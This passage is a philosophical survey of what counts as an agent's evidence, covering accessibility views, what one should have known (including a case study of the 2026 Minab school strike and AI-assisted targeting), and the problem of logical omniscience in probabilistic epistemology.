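The most serious objection to the accessibility view is that access does not add up. An agent may be in a position to know one fact and in a position to know another without being in a position to know both. Fassio builds a general problem from this. Let F1 and F2 be two sets of facts and A1, A2 and A3 the only actions open to the agent, who can do just one of them:

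- F1 alone decisively favours A1.
- F2 alone decisively favours A2.
- F1 and F2 together decisively favour A3.

The agent can reach F1 and can reach F2, but cannot reach them together. What ought she to do?

In Fassio's main example, Naoko is a doctor with two test results for a patient who is rapidly getting worse. She has time to read and interpret either result but not both. The first result alone supports cure X, the second alone supports cure Y, and the two together support cure Z. To illustrate with invented numbers, of 1,000 patients like hers, 495 have a disease that only X cures, 495 have one that only Y cures, and 10 have a rare disease that only Z cures. The first test is positive for the X and Z patients, and the second for the Y and Z patients. A positive first test leaves 505 patients, of whom 495, or 98 percent, need X. A positive second test likewise makes it 98 percent likely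 that the patient needs Y. Naoko's patient is positive on both tests, which is true only of the Z patients, so the patient certainly needs Z.

Fassio considers five answers on behalf of the accessibility view and rejects them all. If Naoko ought to prescribe Z because each result is available, she has an obligation that she could meet only by a lucky guess, and avoiding such obligations was the reason for preferring evidence to facts. If she ought to prescribe X and ought to prescribe Y, she will do wrong whatever she does, and she could never recognise the conflict. Neither result supports letting her choose freely between X and Y, since each decisively favours one cure and so counts against the other. Denying that such cases occur does not help, because doctors do run out of time.

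To show how common such cases are, Fassio adds one that depends on logic rather than time. A paramedic is searching an ambulance for its only roll of bandage. The roll is in front of her, but in her hurry she doesn't recognise it. The fact that the roll is there favours taking it, while the fact that she hasn't spotted it favours looking elsewhere. She could know either fact but not both, because to know "the roll is here and I don't know it" she would have to know that the roll is here, which would make the second half false.

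This case seems easier than Naoko's. The paramedic's failure to spot the roll is a reason to move on only because it suggests that the roll is elsewhere, and it would no longer suggest that once she recognised the roll in front of her. She ought to take the roll. Naoko's case has no similar solution, because reading the first result leaves the second unchanged.

An anonymous reviewer of Fassio's article proposed the fifth answer, which is that Naoko should begin with what she already knows. If that supports reading one of the results, she may read either, and then she ought to prescribe whatever that result supports. Fassio grants that this is intuitive for Naoko but objects with a version of Lord's father who knows he ought to listen to his wife. On this answer, what she told him counts as a reason, but so does his awareness that he heard nothing from her, and he cannot know both. The reply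 to the paramedic case works here too, because if he had listened as he ought, it would be false that he heard nothing.

Fassio also objects that the fifth answer gives up much of what made the accessibility view attractive, and this objection is harder to avoid. On this answer, someone who has no idea that boiling lobsters alive causes them excruciating pain, and no reason to find out, does nothing wrong by boiling them. Fassio thinks such ignorance is at most an excuse. The answer is right about Naoko, but it relies on both the evidence she has now and the evidence she will have later, much as Kiesewetter's own account does.

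### Ranking facts by how easy they are to reach

Williamson used an earlier form of the argument in *Knowledge and its Limits*, in a passage that Simion quotes. Suppose someone is in a position to know any one of the propositions *p*₁ to *p*ₙ but not all of them, because she can only attend to so much. She knows only *p*₁. A further claim *q* is highly probable given all of the propositions together and highly improbable given any smaller selection. If evidence is whatever she is in a position to know, *q* is highly probable on her evidence. Williamson finds it more plausible that *q* is improbable, since its high probability depends on facts that she is not in a position to know together. Naoko's patient fits this pattern, since the rare disease has a probability of about 2 percent given either result alone and 100 percent given both.

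Simion replies that her limit on quantity already deals with this. An agent's evidence includes only as many facts as a thinker of her type can take in at once, and when there are more, the most easily available ones count. In vision these are the facts at the centre of the visual field, the brightest and the clearest. If the first result is on Naoko's screen and the second is in a small window at the edge, her evidence includes the first and she ought to prescribe X. Mueller (2022), in *A Potential Perspective for Potential Perspectivism*, also answers Fassio by defining what is available to an agent in terms of sets of facts rather than single facts.

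This meets Williamson's argument as he stated it, because facts that the agent cannot take in together no longer all belong to her evidence, but it does not always settle which of them do. Williamson suggested to Simion that too many facts might be equally easy to reach. Simion thinks such ties are rare, and that where they occur, as with simple truths of arithmetic, other obligations determine what the agent should attend to. But if Naoko's two results are side by side in the same type, she has no more obligation to read one than the other. The sensible verdict is that she may read either and should then act on what she reads, which is also the reviewer's answer.

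Another weakness of ranking facts by ease of access is that the easiest facts to take in are often not the ones that matter. A bright advertisement in the middle of Jill's desk may be easier to read than a faint allergy warning on John's chart. If she has time to read only one, the ranking includes the advertisement in her evidence and leaves out the warning. Ranking facts by importance would avoid this, but Jill can't tell how important a text is until she has read it. At best she can rely on what she already knows about where important facts tend to be.

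Simion also tries to use Williamson's case against him. In her version, a detective hears that John is a butler, that John is a very nice man with an impeccable record, and that the only butler who fits that description was seen stabbing the victim. Wishful thinking keeps the detective from believing the third claim, and he concludes from the first two that John is innocent. Simion argues that if evidence is knowledge, his conclusion is justified, and it plainly isn't.

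The example does not answer Williamson. His case depends on a person who cannot attend to all the facts at once, but anyone can attend to three short sentences. And on Simion's own account, wishful thinking does not limit what a person is in a position to know. The example is also a weaker objection to the narrow view than it looks, because the detective presumably knows that someone *told* him about the stabbing. If evidence is knowledge, that fact is part of his evidence, and it makes John's guilt very probable. Simion needs a detective who does not even register that he was told, and such a detective would be much like Lord's father at breakfast.

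### Too little time, and facts best left unread

Kiesewetter's three objections to wide views of availability concern time, joint belief and facts that an agent would rightly never look at. The first is that an agent may have to act before she could learn a fact within her reach. Excluding what she is only in a position to come to know rules out the handbook and the telephone call, but even reading a sentence takes time. If John will die unless Jill acts this second, a warning that takes ten seconds to read is no use to her. A defender of the accessibility view can successfully answer this objection with a small change, by counting only what the agent could take in before she must act.

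The objection about joint belief is that an agent may be able to believe each of several facts but not all of them together. This is Naoko's problem. Simion's ranking solves it only when one set of facts is easier to reach than the others and how easy facts are to reach is a good indication of how much they matter.

The remaining objection is the hardest for the accessibility view. Suppose John has stopped breathing and Jill is rightly watching his chest. A poster in large type about a conference on skin complaints is in plain view on the wall behind him, and its small print identifies C as the cure. Jill could read it without moving her head. But she has no reason to read it and a very good reason not to, so it would be odd if what she ought to give John later for his skin depended on the poster. Lord would resist this. According to Fassio, Lord considers a variant in which the father has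 no reason to listen to anything his wife tells him, and still holds that it is wrong of the father not to collect his son. That is difficult to accept, because a man with no reason at all to listen makes no mistake by reading on.

Defenders of the accessibility view can best reply by counting only those facts in plain view that the agent's existing evidence gives her reason to attend to. The warning on the packet counts, because a doctor who is about to give a drug has good reason to read what is printed on it. The poster doesn't count, because her evidence gives her no such reason to read it.

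## The view that evidence includes what the agent should have known

On the accessibility view, a fact that an agent would have to go and find is not part of her evidence, even if finding it is part of her job. Suppose a doctor believes that stress causes stomach ulcers because she has never opened the journals with the research that points to bacteria. Her patients could still complain that she should have known better, and the complaint seems to be about the treatment she gives them today as well as her past reading habits.

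### What others are entitled to expect

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg takes this complaint at face value. In *Should have known* (2017), Goldberg argues that a person should have known a fact when three conditions hold:

- Other people have, or would have, legitimate expectations about what she knows.
- She could meet those expectations only by knowing the fact.
- She does not know it.

Goldberg claims, controversially, that someone can meet all three conditions even if her evidence at the time did not put her in a position to know the fact. He therefore agrees with the narrower views about what evidence the ulcer doctor had, but denies that this settles whether her belief is justified.

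The expectations come from social and professional practices. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* gives everyday examples, such as expecting pharmacists to know the side effects of drugs and lawyers to know the law. In an abstract for the Ruhr University Bochum workshop *Doxastic Agency & Epistemic Responsibility*, Goldberg separates being entitled to expect something from having reason to believe it will happen. A patient who has heard that his doctor is lazy may predict that she has not read the research, but he is still entitled to expect her to have read it.

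According to *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, a chapter by Simion, Goldberg assesses beliefs in two stages. A belief must first come from a reliable process and pass a minimal check for coherence. A broader expectation can then disqualify it, much as an applicant who meets every criterion in a job advertisement can lose the job by arriving in flip-flops. The ulcer doctor's belief may pass the first stage, since she learned about ulcers from generally reliable textbooks, but it fails the second.

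Jennifer Lackey calls this kind of disqualification normative defeat. An ordinary defeater is a doubt or belief a person has that undermines another of her beliefs. A normative defeater is one she *ought* to have, because it indicates that her belief is false or unreliable, and it undermines that belief whether or not she has the defeater.

A defeater takes support away from a belief without putting anything in its place. If a bulletin Jill should have read identifies C as the cure, adding its content to her evidence would again oblige her to guess, because she hasn't read it. On the more defensible version of the view, what she should have known counts only as a defeater. It can stop her from relying on a belief, but it cannot require her to act on information she has never seen.

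### Harman's newspaper reader

Missing evidence can also prevent knowledge when nobody is at fault. Gilbert Harman's *Thought* (1973) describes the assassination of a political leader. A reporter sees it and telephones the story to his newspaper, which prints it. The leader's associates fear a coup and announce on national television that the bullet killed a bodyguard instead. A woman reads the true report but misses the broadcast, which everyone around her has heard. Harman judges that she has a justified true belief that the leader is dead, but does not know it. The same judgment applies if the denials are in other newspapers, lying unread on her table.

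If Harman is right, anyone who equates evidence with knowledge must accept that the broadcast changes her evidence. Her evidence no longer includes the leader's death, only the fact that a newspaper reported it. That fact still makes the death very probable, so for most purposes she ought to act as before.

The case gives Goldberg less support than it seems to. The woman has not neglected any duty, and the evidence she lacks is misleading, so watching television that evening would have made her less confident of something true. Lacking evidence that others have therefore does not always leave a person worse informed about the question that matters to her.

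### Constructive knowledge

The law often treats people as knowing what they would have learned by taking reasonable care, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. The Limitation Act 1980, which sets time limits for lawsuits in England and Wales, is a clear example. An injured person generally has three years to sue, counted from the injury or, if later, from the date she knew the main facts about it. Section 14(3) provides that "a person's knowledge includes knowledge which he might reasonably have been expected to acquire". This covers facts she could have observed or found out herself, and facts she could have learned from an expert it was reasonable to consult. But the Act does not treat her as knowing a fact that only an expert could have uncovered, as long as she took all reasonable steps to get advice and act on it.

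Suppose a factory worker has a worsening cough and never sees a doctor, who would have traced it to dust at work. The three years may run out before she learns the cause. The Act determines who bears the loss from her ignorance, and it counts the knowledge as hers only "for the purposes of this section". It does not imply that she ought to have sued when she had no idea that she had a claim. The legal idea fits Goldberg's claim that people can hold ignorance against one another, but it does not support the further claim that the missing facts were part of the worker's evidence when she acted.

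### A separate failure to inquire

According to a rival analysis, the ulcer doctor's treatment fits the evidence she has, and her fault is that she failed to inquire earlier, like the Jill who went to bed instead of reading. Feldman, whose account of evidence is among the narrowest, holds that whether a person should look for new evidence depends on her options and what she cares about. He therefore considers it a moral or practical question, not strictly one about how well she handles evidence.

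Simion rejects Feldman's classification but gives a good argument for distinguishing the two faults. Greg and Dave are detectives at the same crime scene. Greg glances around, finds nothing and forms no belief about the butler. Dave searches thoroughly and finds conclusive evidence that the butler is guilty, but cannot bring himself to believe it because the butler is his friend. Both fall short of what people expect of detectives, but only Dave fails to believe what his evidence supports. An account based on expectations alone doesn't capture this difference. Goldberg could reasonably answer that detectives face two expectations, to search and to believe what they find, but that would mean accepting the distinction on which the rival analysis rests.

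Simion also objects that expectations can be unjust. In a society whose members routinely distrust people who report sexual assault, nobody expects anyone to believe a victim, so ignoring her testimony would breach no expectation. Goldberg holds that a practice can create entitlements only if people have good practical reason to take part in it. Simion replies that a bad practice can pass this test if the society punishes those who abandon it. This objection is a serious problem for Goldberg's broader theory that all norms for belief come from social expectations, but a less serious one for the modest claim that patients are entitled to expect doctors to keep up with medicine.

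### The withdrawn drug

The two analyses agree about many cases, including that of the ulcer doctor, who is at fault on both. They differ when an agent has neglected to read something she should have and it is too late to read it.

Change Jill's case so that last week's safety bulletin withdrew drug A because it kills patients with John's complaint. Jill should have read the bulletin but did not, and she must now treat John at once. Besides A, she has an old cream that is certain to help a little and is worth 40 on the scale used earlier. She knows that she skipped the bulletin, but bulletins of this kind give such a warning about any particular drug only about once in a thousand issues. On her evidence, the expected values are:

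- Drug A: 0.999 × 80 + 0.001 × (−1000) = about 79
- Old cream: 40

On the rival analysis, Jill ought to give A, although she ought to have read the bulletin last week. On the should-have-known view, she must not rely on her belief that A is safe, so she ought to give the cream. She can do so without gambling, because she knows which tube contains it.

But another doctor, Omar, has exactly the same information as Jill and returned only this morning from a month's leave, so nobody expects him to have read the bulletin yet. If he were treating John, the should-have-known view would let him give A while requiring Jill to give the cream. It is hard to see why John's treatment should depend on whether his doctor was lazy or on leave, when both have the same grounds for thinking that A is safe. John does have a claim against Jill that he lacks against Omar, as a defender could point out, but it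 was a claim that she read the bulletin, and she has already failed to do that. The rival analysis gives the better answer about what to do now, and the should-have-known view explains why John's family can blame Jill and not Omar.

The rival analysis is also less lenient than it appears, because an agent's evidence often includes signs of her neglect. If *p* is the probability that A is lethal, A beats the cream only when 80(1 − *p*) − 1000*p* > 40, or when *p* is below about 0.037. A doctor who had ignored the bulletins for ten years might well have to put the risk higher than that. If so, she ought to give the cream on the evidence she has, because she knows her information is old.

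### Whether missing evidence has any content

One objection to the should-have-known view is that evidence nobody has gathered has no definite content, so the agent's decision can't be judged against it. This objection fails for the bulletin the agent didn't read, because its text existed last week and anyone who read it would have learned the same thing.

The objection is much stronger when the neglected inquiry would have produced new evidence. Suppose Jill should have given John an allergy test that is wrong 10 percent of the time, partly because of chance variation in the sample. If she never took a sample, there may be no fact about what the result would have been. We can still say that she ought to have run the test, because its expected benefit was greater than its cost, but not that she ought to act on its result.

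What an agent should have known can also depend on how far an inquiry goes. If Harman's newspaper reader had turned on the television, she would have had reason to doubt that the assassination had happened. If she had then investigated the broadcast, she might have discovered the cover-up and become certain again. Goldberg's conditions help because they apply to a particular fact that others are entitled to expect a person to know. They give a clear result for a doctor who should have read a particular bulletin, but not for one who should just have "looked into it".

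### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab. Counts of the dead vary. A July letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cites reports that at least 175 people died, about 120 of them children. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible and that the cause was outdated intelligence. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it as part of the base, even though the building had acquired a fence, public entrances and a painted sports field between 2013 and 2016.

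Later reports add to this account but don't settle it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times finding that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, using a tool not linked to the official target database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* draws on CNN's reporting. In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly named reliance on Palantir's AI system, old intelligence, and cuts to civilian-protection staff as contributing factors. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

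Whether the decision to strike was reasonable depends on which evidence we use to judge it. An officer who saw only the database entry had evidence that the building was military. According to Semafor's report, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt this unless they compared old and new satellite photographs. Judged by the entry alone, the choice of target looks reasonable, and the fault lies with whoever failed to update the entry.

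Planners who received the warnings, or who knew that the imagery was seven years old, had more evidence than that. They were like the doctor who knows she has ignored ten years of bulletins, except that they had another option. The building was not going to move, so they could have checked it or left it off the list. The evidence they had already seen counted against striking it unchecked. The analyst's note, however, apparently never reached the commanders. Whether the US military still "knew" what was in it depends on what it takes for an organisation to know something.

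The law of war sets a wider standard. According to Just Security, it requires planners to do everything feasible to verify a target, and treats failure to do so as a separate violation from hitting a civilian building. That separation matches the rival analysis. But the United States also accepts an attacker's good-faith belief about a target only if it was reasonable, and a belief based on unchecked, years-old data may not be. The law can therefore count neglected evidence twice, first as a failure to verify and then in judging whether the attacker's belief was reasonable.

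This wider standard is right for the operation as a whole. The missing evidence was specific, since commercial satellite images already showed the school, and the military had time to look at them. Speed is a poor excuse, because commanders who choose a pace that leaves no time for checking are responsible for what they fail to check. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that an AI-enabled targeting platform helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that such systems turn faulty intelligence into decisions faster and leave fewer chances to verify it. Individual officers are harder to judge, because the public record does not show who received the warnings or whether anyone did the optional vetting of the target.

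## Whether evidence supports everything that follows from it

Jill's notes on the two drugs entail that C is the cure, so ordinary probability theory makes that claim certain even though she has no time to work it out. The earlier accounts of evidence could not easily avoid this result, because the theory makes everything her evidence entails certain, whichever facts that evidence includes.

### From the axioms to omniscience

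Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, states the axioms of probability in this form:

- Every logical truth has probability 1.
- No proposition has a negative probability.
- If two propositions exclude each other logically, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

If A entails B, then B is at least as probable as A, however hard it is to see the connection. A and not-B exclude each other, so the probability of "A or not-B" is P(A) + P(not-B), which equals P(A) + 1 − P(B). No probability is greater than 1, so P(A) ≤ P(B).

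This may be harmless as a description of how strongly evidence supports a claim. But many philosophers also accept probabilism, the view that a rational person's credences obey the same axioms, which implies that a rational person must be logically omniscient. One of Dogramaci's examples involves three principles of set theory, the Axiom of Choice, Zorn's lemma and the Well-Ordering Theorem, which are equivalent given the other standard axioms. If probabilism is true, it was irrational to be more confident in one than another even before anyone had proved them equivalent.

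### Doubting VP ≠ VNP in October 2026

A recent theorem, VP ≠ VNP, illustrates the problem. It is an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture P ≠ NP and had been open since the late 1970s. It implies that no method using a reasonable number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity defined for any square grid of numbers. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", wrote that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November, both with versions for the proof checker Lean.

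A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so there is a logical truth of the form "if these axioms hold, then VP ≠ VNP". Its probability was 1 in October as well as in December. So according to probabilism, a complexity theorist who accepted the axioms in October and was 95 percent confident that VP ≠ VNP should have been certain, although nobody had a proof.

The theory also has trouble explaining why news of the proofs surely gave her a reason to become more confident, since a probability that is already 1 cannot rise. Skipper and Bjerring argue in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that the orthodox theory leaves no room for learning logic, because nobody can learn what they already know.

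Was her doubt in October a failure of rationality? Some philosophers answer that it was, though a forgivable one.

### Omniscience as the standard

David Christensen defends this answer with an example. Kelly knows that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger and that she is near one, but she doesn't connect the two facts. Cherry also knows that being near a grizzly cub is dangerous, but she doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly, because Cherry lacks a fact she would need to reach that conclusion.

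Christensen uses the story to answer an objection from Richard Foley, who argued that if knowing all of logic is an ideal, so is knowing everything else, and nobody thinks that rationality requires knowing everything. Christensen replies that the two ideals are different. Correcting every mistake like Kelly's would produce a thinker who misses no logical consequence, but Cherry's reasoning has no mistakes to correct.

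Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, argues that a demon who gave someone false experiences could make her wrong about almost everything around her while leaving her perfectly rational. If the demon instead made contradictions seem true to her, it would damage her rationality. Smithies explains the difference by saying that experience justifies our beliefs about the world, whereas logical truths themselves justify us in believing them. On this view, the complexity theorist had full justification for certainty in October but no way of using it. Someone who guesses a theorem and someone who proves it have equal justification for believing it, but only the person with the proof believes it on the basis of good reasoning.

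No human could meet this standard. Christensen compares it to perfect play in chess, which is beyond even a superb player like Garry Kasparov. In epistemology, Christensen writes, "we need not grade on effort". It is a further question whether what people ought to do is also independent of what they can do.

Defenders of omniscience still need to explain why uncertainty about logic often looks sensible. Christensen imagines that he has proved a fairly complex theorem and checked the proof several times. He should not bet his house against a nickel that the proof is correct. If the house is worth $300,000, the bet is a good one only if the chance of an error is below about one in six million, and nobody's checking is that reliable. Smithies replies that Christensen should take the bet by the ideal standard but decline it by ordinary standards, which take human limits into account. These standards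 start from the ideal ranking of the options and exclude those that the person can't take on the basis of good enough reasoning. For example, a squash player who has just lost badly should ideally shake his opponent's hand, but if he is so angry that he might hit his opponent with the racket, he should leave the court instead.

Having credences closer to the ideal ones does not always make a person more rational in the ordinary sense. Smithies describes a list of 50 theorems and 50 logical falsehoods, so complicated that a person can do no better than chance at telling them apart. She ought to have a credence of 0.5 in each. If she guessed and was right about all of them by luck, her credences would be nearly ideal, but she would have reasoned badly.

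### Carr on ideal and ordinary norms

Carr, in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, argues that the two standards use the same "ought". Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. If she is still an hour from the library at 5:40, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements follow from the library's rules, but the second applies given that she will be late. In the same way, the complexity theorist ought to have been certain that VP ≠ VNP and, given that she had no proof, ought to have been less than certain. So ideal norms apply to human beings even though we can't satisfy them.

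Carr also asks those who want a lower standard which limits should lower it. People usually excuse poor memory and slow calculation but not bias or wishful thinking, though bias and wishful thinking may be just as universal. Carr finds no sharp boundary between the two kinds of limit and concludes that any boundary we draw will depend on convention or context.

The inferences we accept depend partly on convention, as the example of an imaginary mathematician called Fictional Lagrange illustrates. He infers directly from the axioms of arithmetic that every natural number is the sum of four squares. This inference can never lead from truth to falsehood, yet most of us would call it a lucky guess. Carr, drawing on earlier work by Dogramaci, suggests that people need to share a small set of manageable rules so that they can trust one another's conclusions. Lagrange's inference is not in the set,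 though a different community might have chosen different rules.

Carr's challenge is a good one, and anyone who thinks the theorist was blameless in October but Kelly was not has to address it. But it doesn't show that a limited agent should use the ideal standard when it has to act, because an agent can need to know a standard even if that standard is conventional, as drivers need to know speed limits.

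### Whether Kelly's mistake shows so much

Dogramaci thinks defenders of omniscience confuse two meanings of "ideal". An ideally rational person might be someone who never breaks a norm of rationality, or someone with unlimited memory, speed and computing power. A person who never breaks a norm would need unlimited powers only if some norm required us to calculate as much as possible. Dogramaci sees no more reason to believe in such a norm than in one requiring singers to sing as fast as they can.

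If no norm of that kind exists, something else must explain what Kelly did wrong. Dogramaci draws the explanation from Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986), which advises people not to clutter their minds with pointless conclusions. Anyone who knows that birds fly could infer that birds fly or the moon is made of cheese, and could go on drawing such conclusions for ever, but it is no failing to stop. Harman adds an exception, which Dogramaci develops into a rule that you are required to believe a claim if it interests you, or ought to, and you either recognise that it follows from what you know or it follows by a simple step. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, and the conclusion is one step away. This also weakens the comparison with chess, because a player has to move on her turn, while a thinker can often leave a question alone.

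The rule against clutter covers the infinitely many logical truths that nobody cares about. It cannot by itself excuse the complexity theorist, because she cared a great deal about VP ≠ VNP. Dogramaci's rule does excuse her, because the theorem was not a simple consequence of what she knew and she had not recognised that it followed. A defender of omniscience might reply that anyone interested in a theorem ought to be interested in every step towards it, and each step is simple. But until someone finds the proof, nobody can tell which of the countless simple consequences belong to it.

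A further objection doesn't rely on human limits. In another of Christensen's examples, he proves a theorem after having coffee with his friend Jocko, then hears from a trusted colleague that Jocko has been drugging people's coffee. The drug causes reasoning errors in 99 percent of people who take it, and the only symptom most of them notice is sweaty palms, which he has. It would be dogmatic for him to reason that the theorem is certain, so he can't have believed it falsely, so he can ignore the warning. Smithies agrees, but holds that Christensen still has justification for certainty and that the warning only prevents him from using it. Skipper argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* that ignoring such warnings would be dogmatic even for a reasoner who never makes mistakes. If that is right, the demand for logical omniscience can conflict with the demand to follow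 one's evidence, and omniscience is doubtful even as an ideal.

### Watson, the bomb and the note

The dispute has practical consequences, because decision theory uses the same probabilities. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) describes a case in which Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless John Watson solves a difficult logic problem by noon. Watson has seconds to solve a problem that takes experienced logicians hours. He then learns that Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach, and the question is whether he may look at it.

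Obviously Watson may look, but the standard theory gives the correct answer probability 1 before he does, because it is a logical truth. Suppose that an explosion is worth −1,000, the effort of looking is worth −1, and the problem has two possible answers. If Watson is already certain of the right answer, answering at once scores 0 and looking scores −1, so looking is a mistake. If his credence in each answer is 0.5, answering at once has an expected score of −500 and looking still scores −1, so looking is better.

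The same thing happens to Jill when her notes entail that C is the cure and the handbook is on the shelf. Finding out which drug is the cure was worth up to 20 points without those notes. On the standard theory, it is worth nothing once she has them, even though she is no better able to tell the drugs apart.

Smithies can say that, by ordinary standards, Watson should look at the note, since he cannot reach the answer by good reasoning in the time he has. That verdict is right, and it is easy to reach because the note is reliable and close. If the note might be wrong, or if Watson had to run across a road to get it, he would have to weigh those risks against his chance of guessing correctly. The ideal probabilities don't include that chance, so even someone who accepts omniscience as the ideal needs another set of probabilities for deciding what to do.

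### Why respecting only the obvious steps is not enough

Elga and Rayo give a one-line proof that a natural repair fails. The repair is to excuse people from seeing remote consequences but still require them to respect obvious ones. For example, nobody who understands the words should be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny.

Let *q*(A) be a person's credence in A, and let A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ be a series of sentences in which each obviously entails the next. Respecting an entailment means having at least as much credence in the conclusion as in the premise. If she respects every step, then

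*q*(A₁) ≤ *q*(A₂) ≤ … ≤ *q*(Aₙ),

and therefore *q*(A₁) ≤ *q*(Aₙ). Many difficult proofs are chains of easy steps. So a person whose credences respect every easy step must be as confident of the final theorem as of the starting point, even if she has never seen the proof.

We could escape the proof by allowing a small drop in credence at each step. If credence could fall by 0.01 each time, a hundred steps could take it from 1 to 0. But someone could then be slightly more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, which is the kind of mistake the repair was supposed to exclude.

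### Respecting logic once one can know it

Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that a person has to treat a logical truth as certain only when she knows that it is one, and has to add the probabilities of two claims only when she knows that they can't both be true. The complexity theorist did not know in October that VP ≠ VNP followed from her axioms, so she broke no rule.

The drawback is that a person can be as illogical as she likes, as long as she doesn't notice. Hacking deliberately avoided saying that anyone who knows some logical facts must also know their easy consequences, because he feared that this would bring omniscience back. He hoped to constrain people's credences with a version of the Dutch book argument, which criticises incoherent credences because a clever bookmaker could use them to sell someone a set of bets that is sure to lose. Hacking's bookmaker would know no more than the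 customer, and Skipper and Bjerring cite Ellery Eells's reply that such a bookmaker will miss any incoherence the customer misses. Kelly could then defend herself by saying that she never noticed the connection.

Dogramaci closes this loophole by replacing what a person knows with what she is in a position to know. Two of the resulting rules are:

- If you have considered *p*, or ought to have, and you are in a position to know *p*, your credence in *p* should be 1.
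- If you have considered *p* and *q*, or ought to have, and you are in a position to know that it is not the case that *p* is true and *q* false, you should be at least as confident of *q* as of *p*.

Dogramaci assumes that people are in a position to know what follows by a simple step but not what follows only by a long proof they don't have. On this assumption, Kelly is at fault and the theorist is not. Dogramaci also thinks that the basic rules govern reasoning over time. When someone considers a claim together with evidence that puts her in a position to know it, she ought to become certain of it on the basis of that evidence, not just happen to become certain at the same moment. This account replaces three neat axioms with a long list of rules. Dogramaci doesn't consider that a defect, because elegance matters more in mathematics than in an account of good reasoning.

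The requirement of certainty is harder to accept. It implies that if Christensen's careful checking puts him in a position to know his theorem, his credence in it should be 1, and he should bet his house against a nickel that it is true. Dogramaci is not troubled by credence 1 in things we know, such as that we have hands, but the house bet is a reason to worry about it.

The rules also barely constrain credences before a proof arrives. They allow Watson to be groundlessly confident of a wrong answer. Dogramaci admits that it is hard to find necessary conditions for a credence to be rational. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) also builds on Hacking's idea. It sets out norms for a logically ignorant person at a given time and an account of how she reduces her ignorance.

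### Counting steps of reasoning

Skipper and Bjerring represent an agent's limited reasoning by *n*, the number of inference steps she can perform, and a fixed set of rules she can use. One sentence *n*-entails another if she can get from the first to the second in at most *n* steps. Suppose her only rule lets her infer either half of an "and" sentence. From "(A and B) and (A and B)" she can reach "A and B" in one step, but she needs two steps to reach A.

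This relation is not transitive. A may *n*-entail B, and B may *n*-entail C, without A *n*-entailing C, because the combined reasoning may take more than *n* steps. Skipper and Bjerring prove a replacement for the rule that a consequence is at least as probable as its premise. If A *n*-entails B and the agent's credence in A is *x*, then there is some reasoning of at most *n* steps after which her credence in B is at least *x*. Similarly, she can become certain of any logical truth she could prove in *n* steps. An agent with *n* = 0 can infer nothing, and as *n* grows without limit she approaches omniscience.

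The chain proof doesn't apply here, because the theory places no logical constraints on the credences an agent has before she reasons. To allow this, Skipper and Bjerring let her treat any set of sentences as possible, even a contradictory one. They therefore have to redefine conditional probability, because the usual formula relies on "A and B" being true exactly when A and B are both true. Their new definition still yields Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

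A more important drawback is that the theory describes what an agent could infer but doesn't require her to infer anything. Kelly could conclude in one step that she is in danger, but she violates no requirement of the theory if she doesn't. Skipper and Bjerring accept this. They cite Harman on clutter and say that a formal theory should not prescribe which inferences people make, just as it should not prescribe which evidence they collect. This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves Kelly's mistake unexplained.

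Counting steps also understates how hard it can be to find a proof. With ten possible moves at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps, and only a few may lead to the theorem. An agent who could easily follow the right sequence might search for a lifetime without finding it. The number *n* can also depend on her tools, since a computer can take some of the steps for her.

### Several sets of credences in one mind

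Elga and Rayo give up the assumption that a person has only one set of credences. They begin with two people trying to complete an English word with four missing letters followed by MT. One writes DREA at once. The other is stuck, although she knows the word "dreamt", can spell it, and would say yes if asked whether it ends in MT. Both have the same information, but the stuck solver can't use it for this task.

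To describe her, Elga and Rayo use an access table. It pairs each kind of situation in which she might make a choice with the probabilities that guide her there:

| Situation | Probability that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling |
|---|---|
| Working on the puzzle, with "dreamt" in mind | High |
| Working on the puzzle, without "dreamt" in mind | Low |

Each row is coherent on its own. A person should choose the option with the highest expected value according to the row for her situation. Before Watson looks at the note, his row can give the correct answer a low probability, so looking is the better choice.

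Logical competence then depends on the whole table. In each situation, a competent person's probabilities must respect the obvious connections among the sentences she is attending to. One row may respect the step from A₁ to A₂ and another the step from A₂ to A₃, but no row has to respect the whole chain. Elga and Rayo apply this to Gottlob Frege, who understood his own system of logic well but didn't see that it was inconsistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to him. Every obvious inference was available to Frege in some situation, but the one that revealed the inconsistency became available only when Russell's letter drew his attention to it.

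Thinking is a way of moving information between rows. In another of Elga and Rayo's examples, Moriarty's associate offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. The sentence is

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)),

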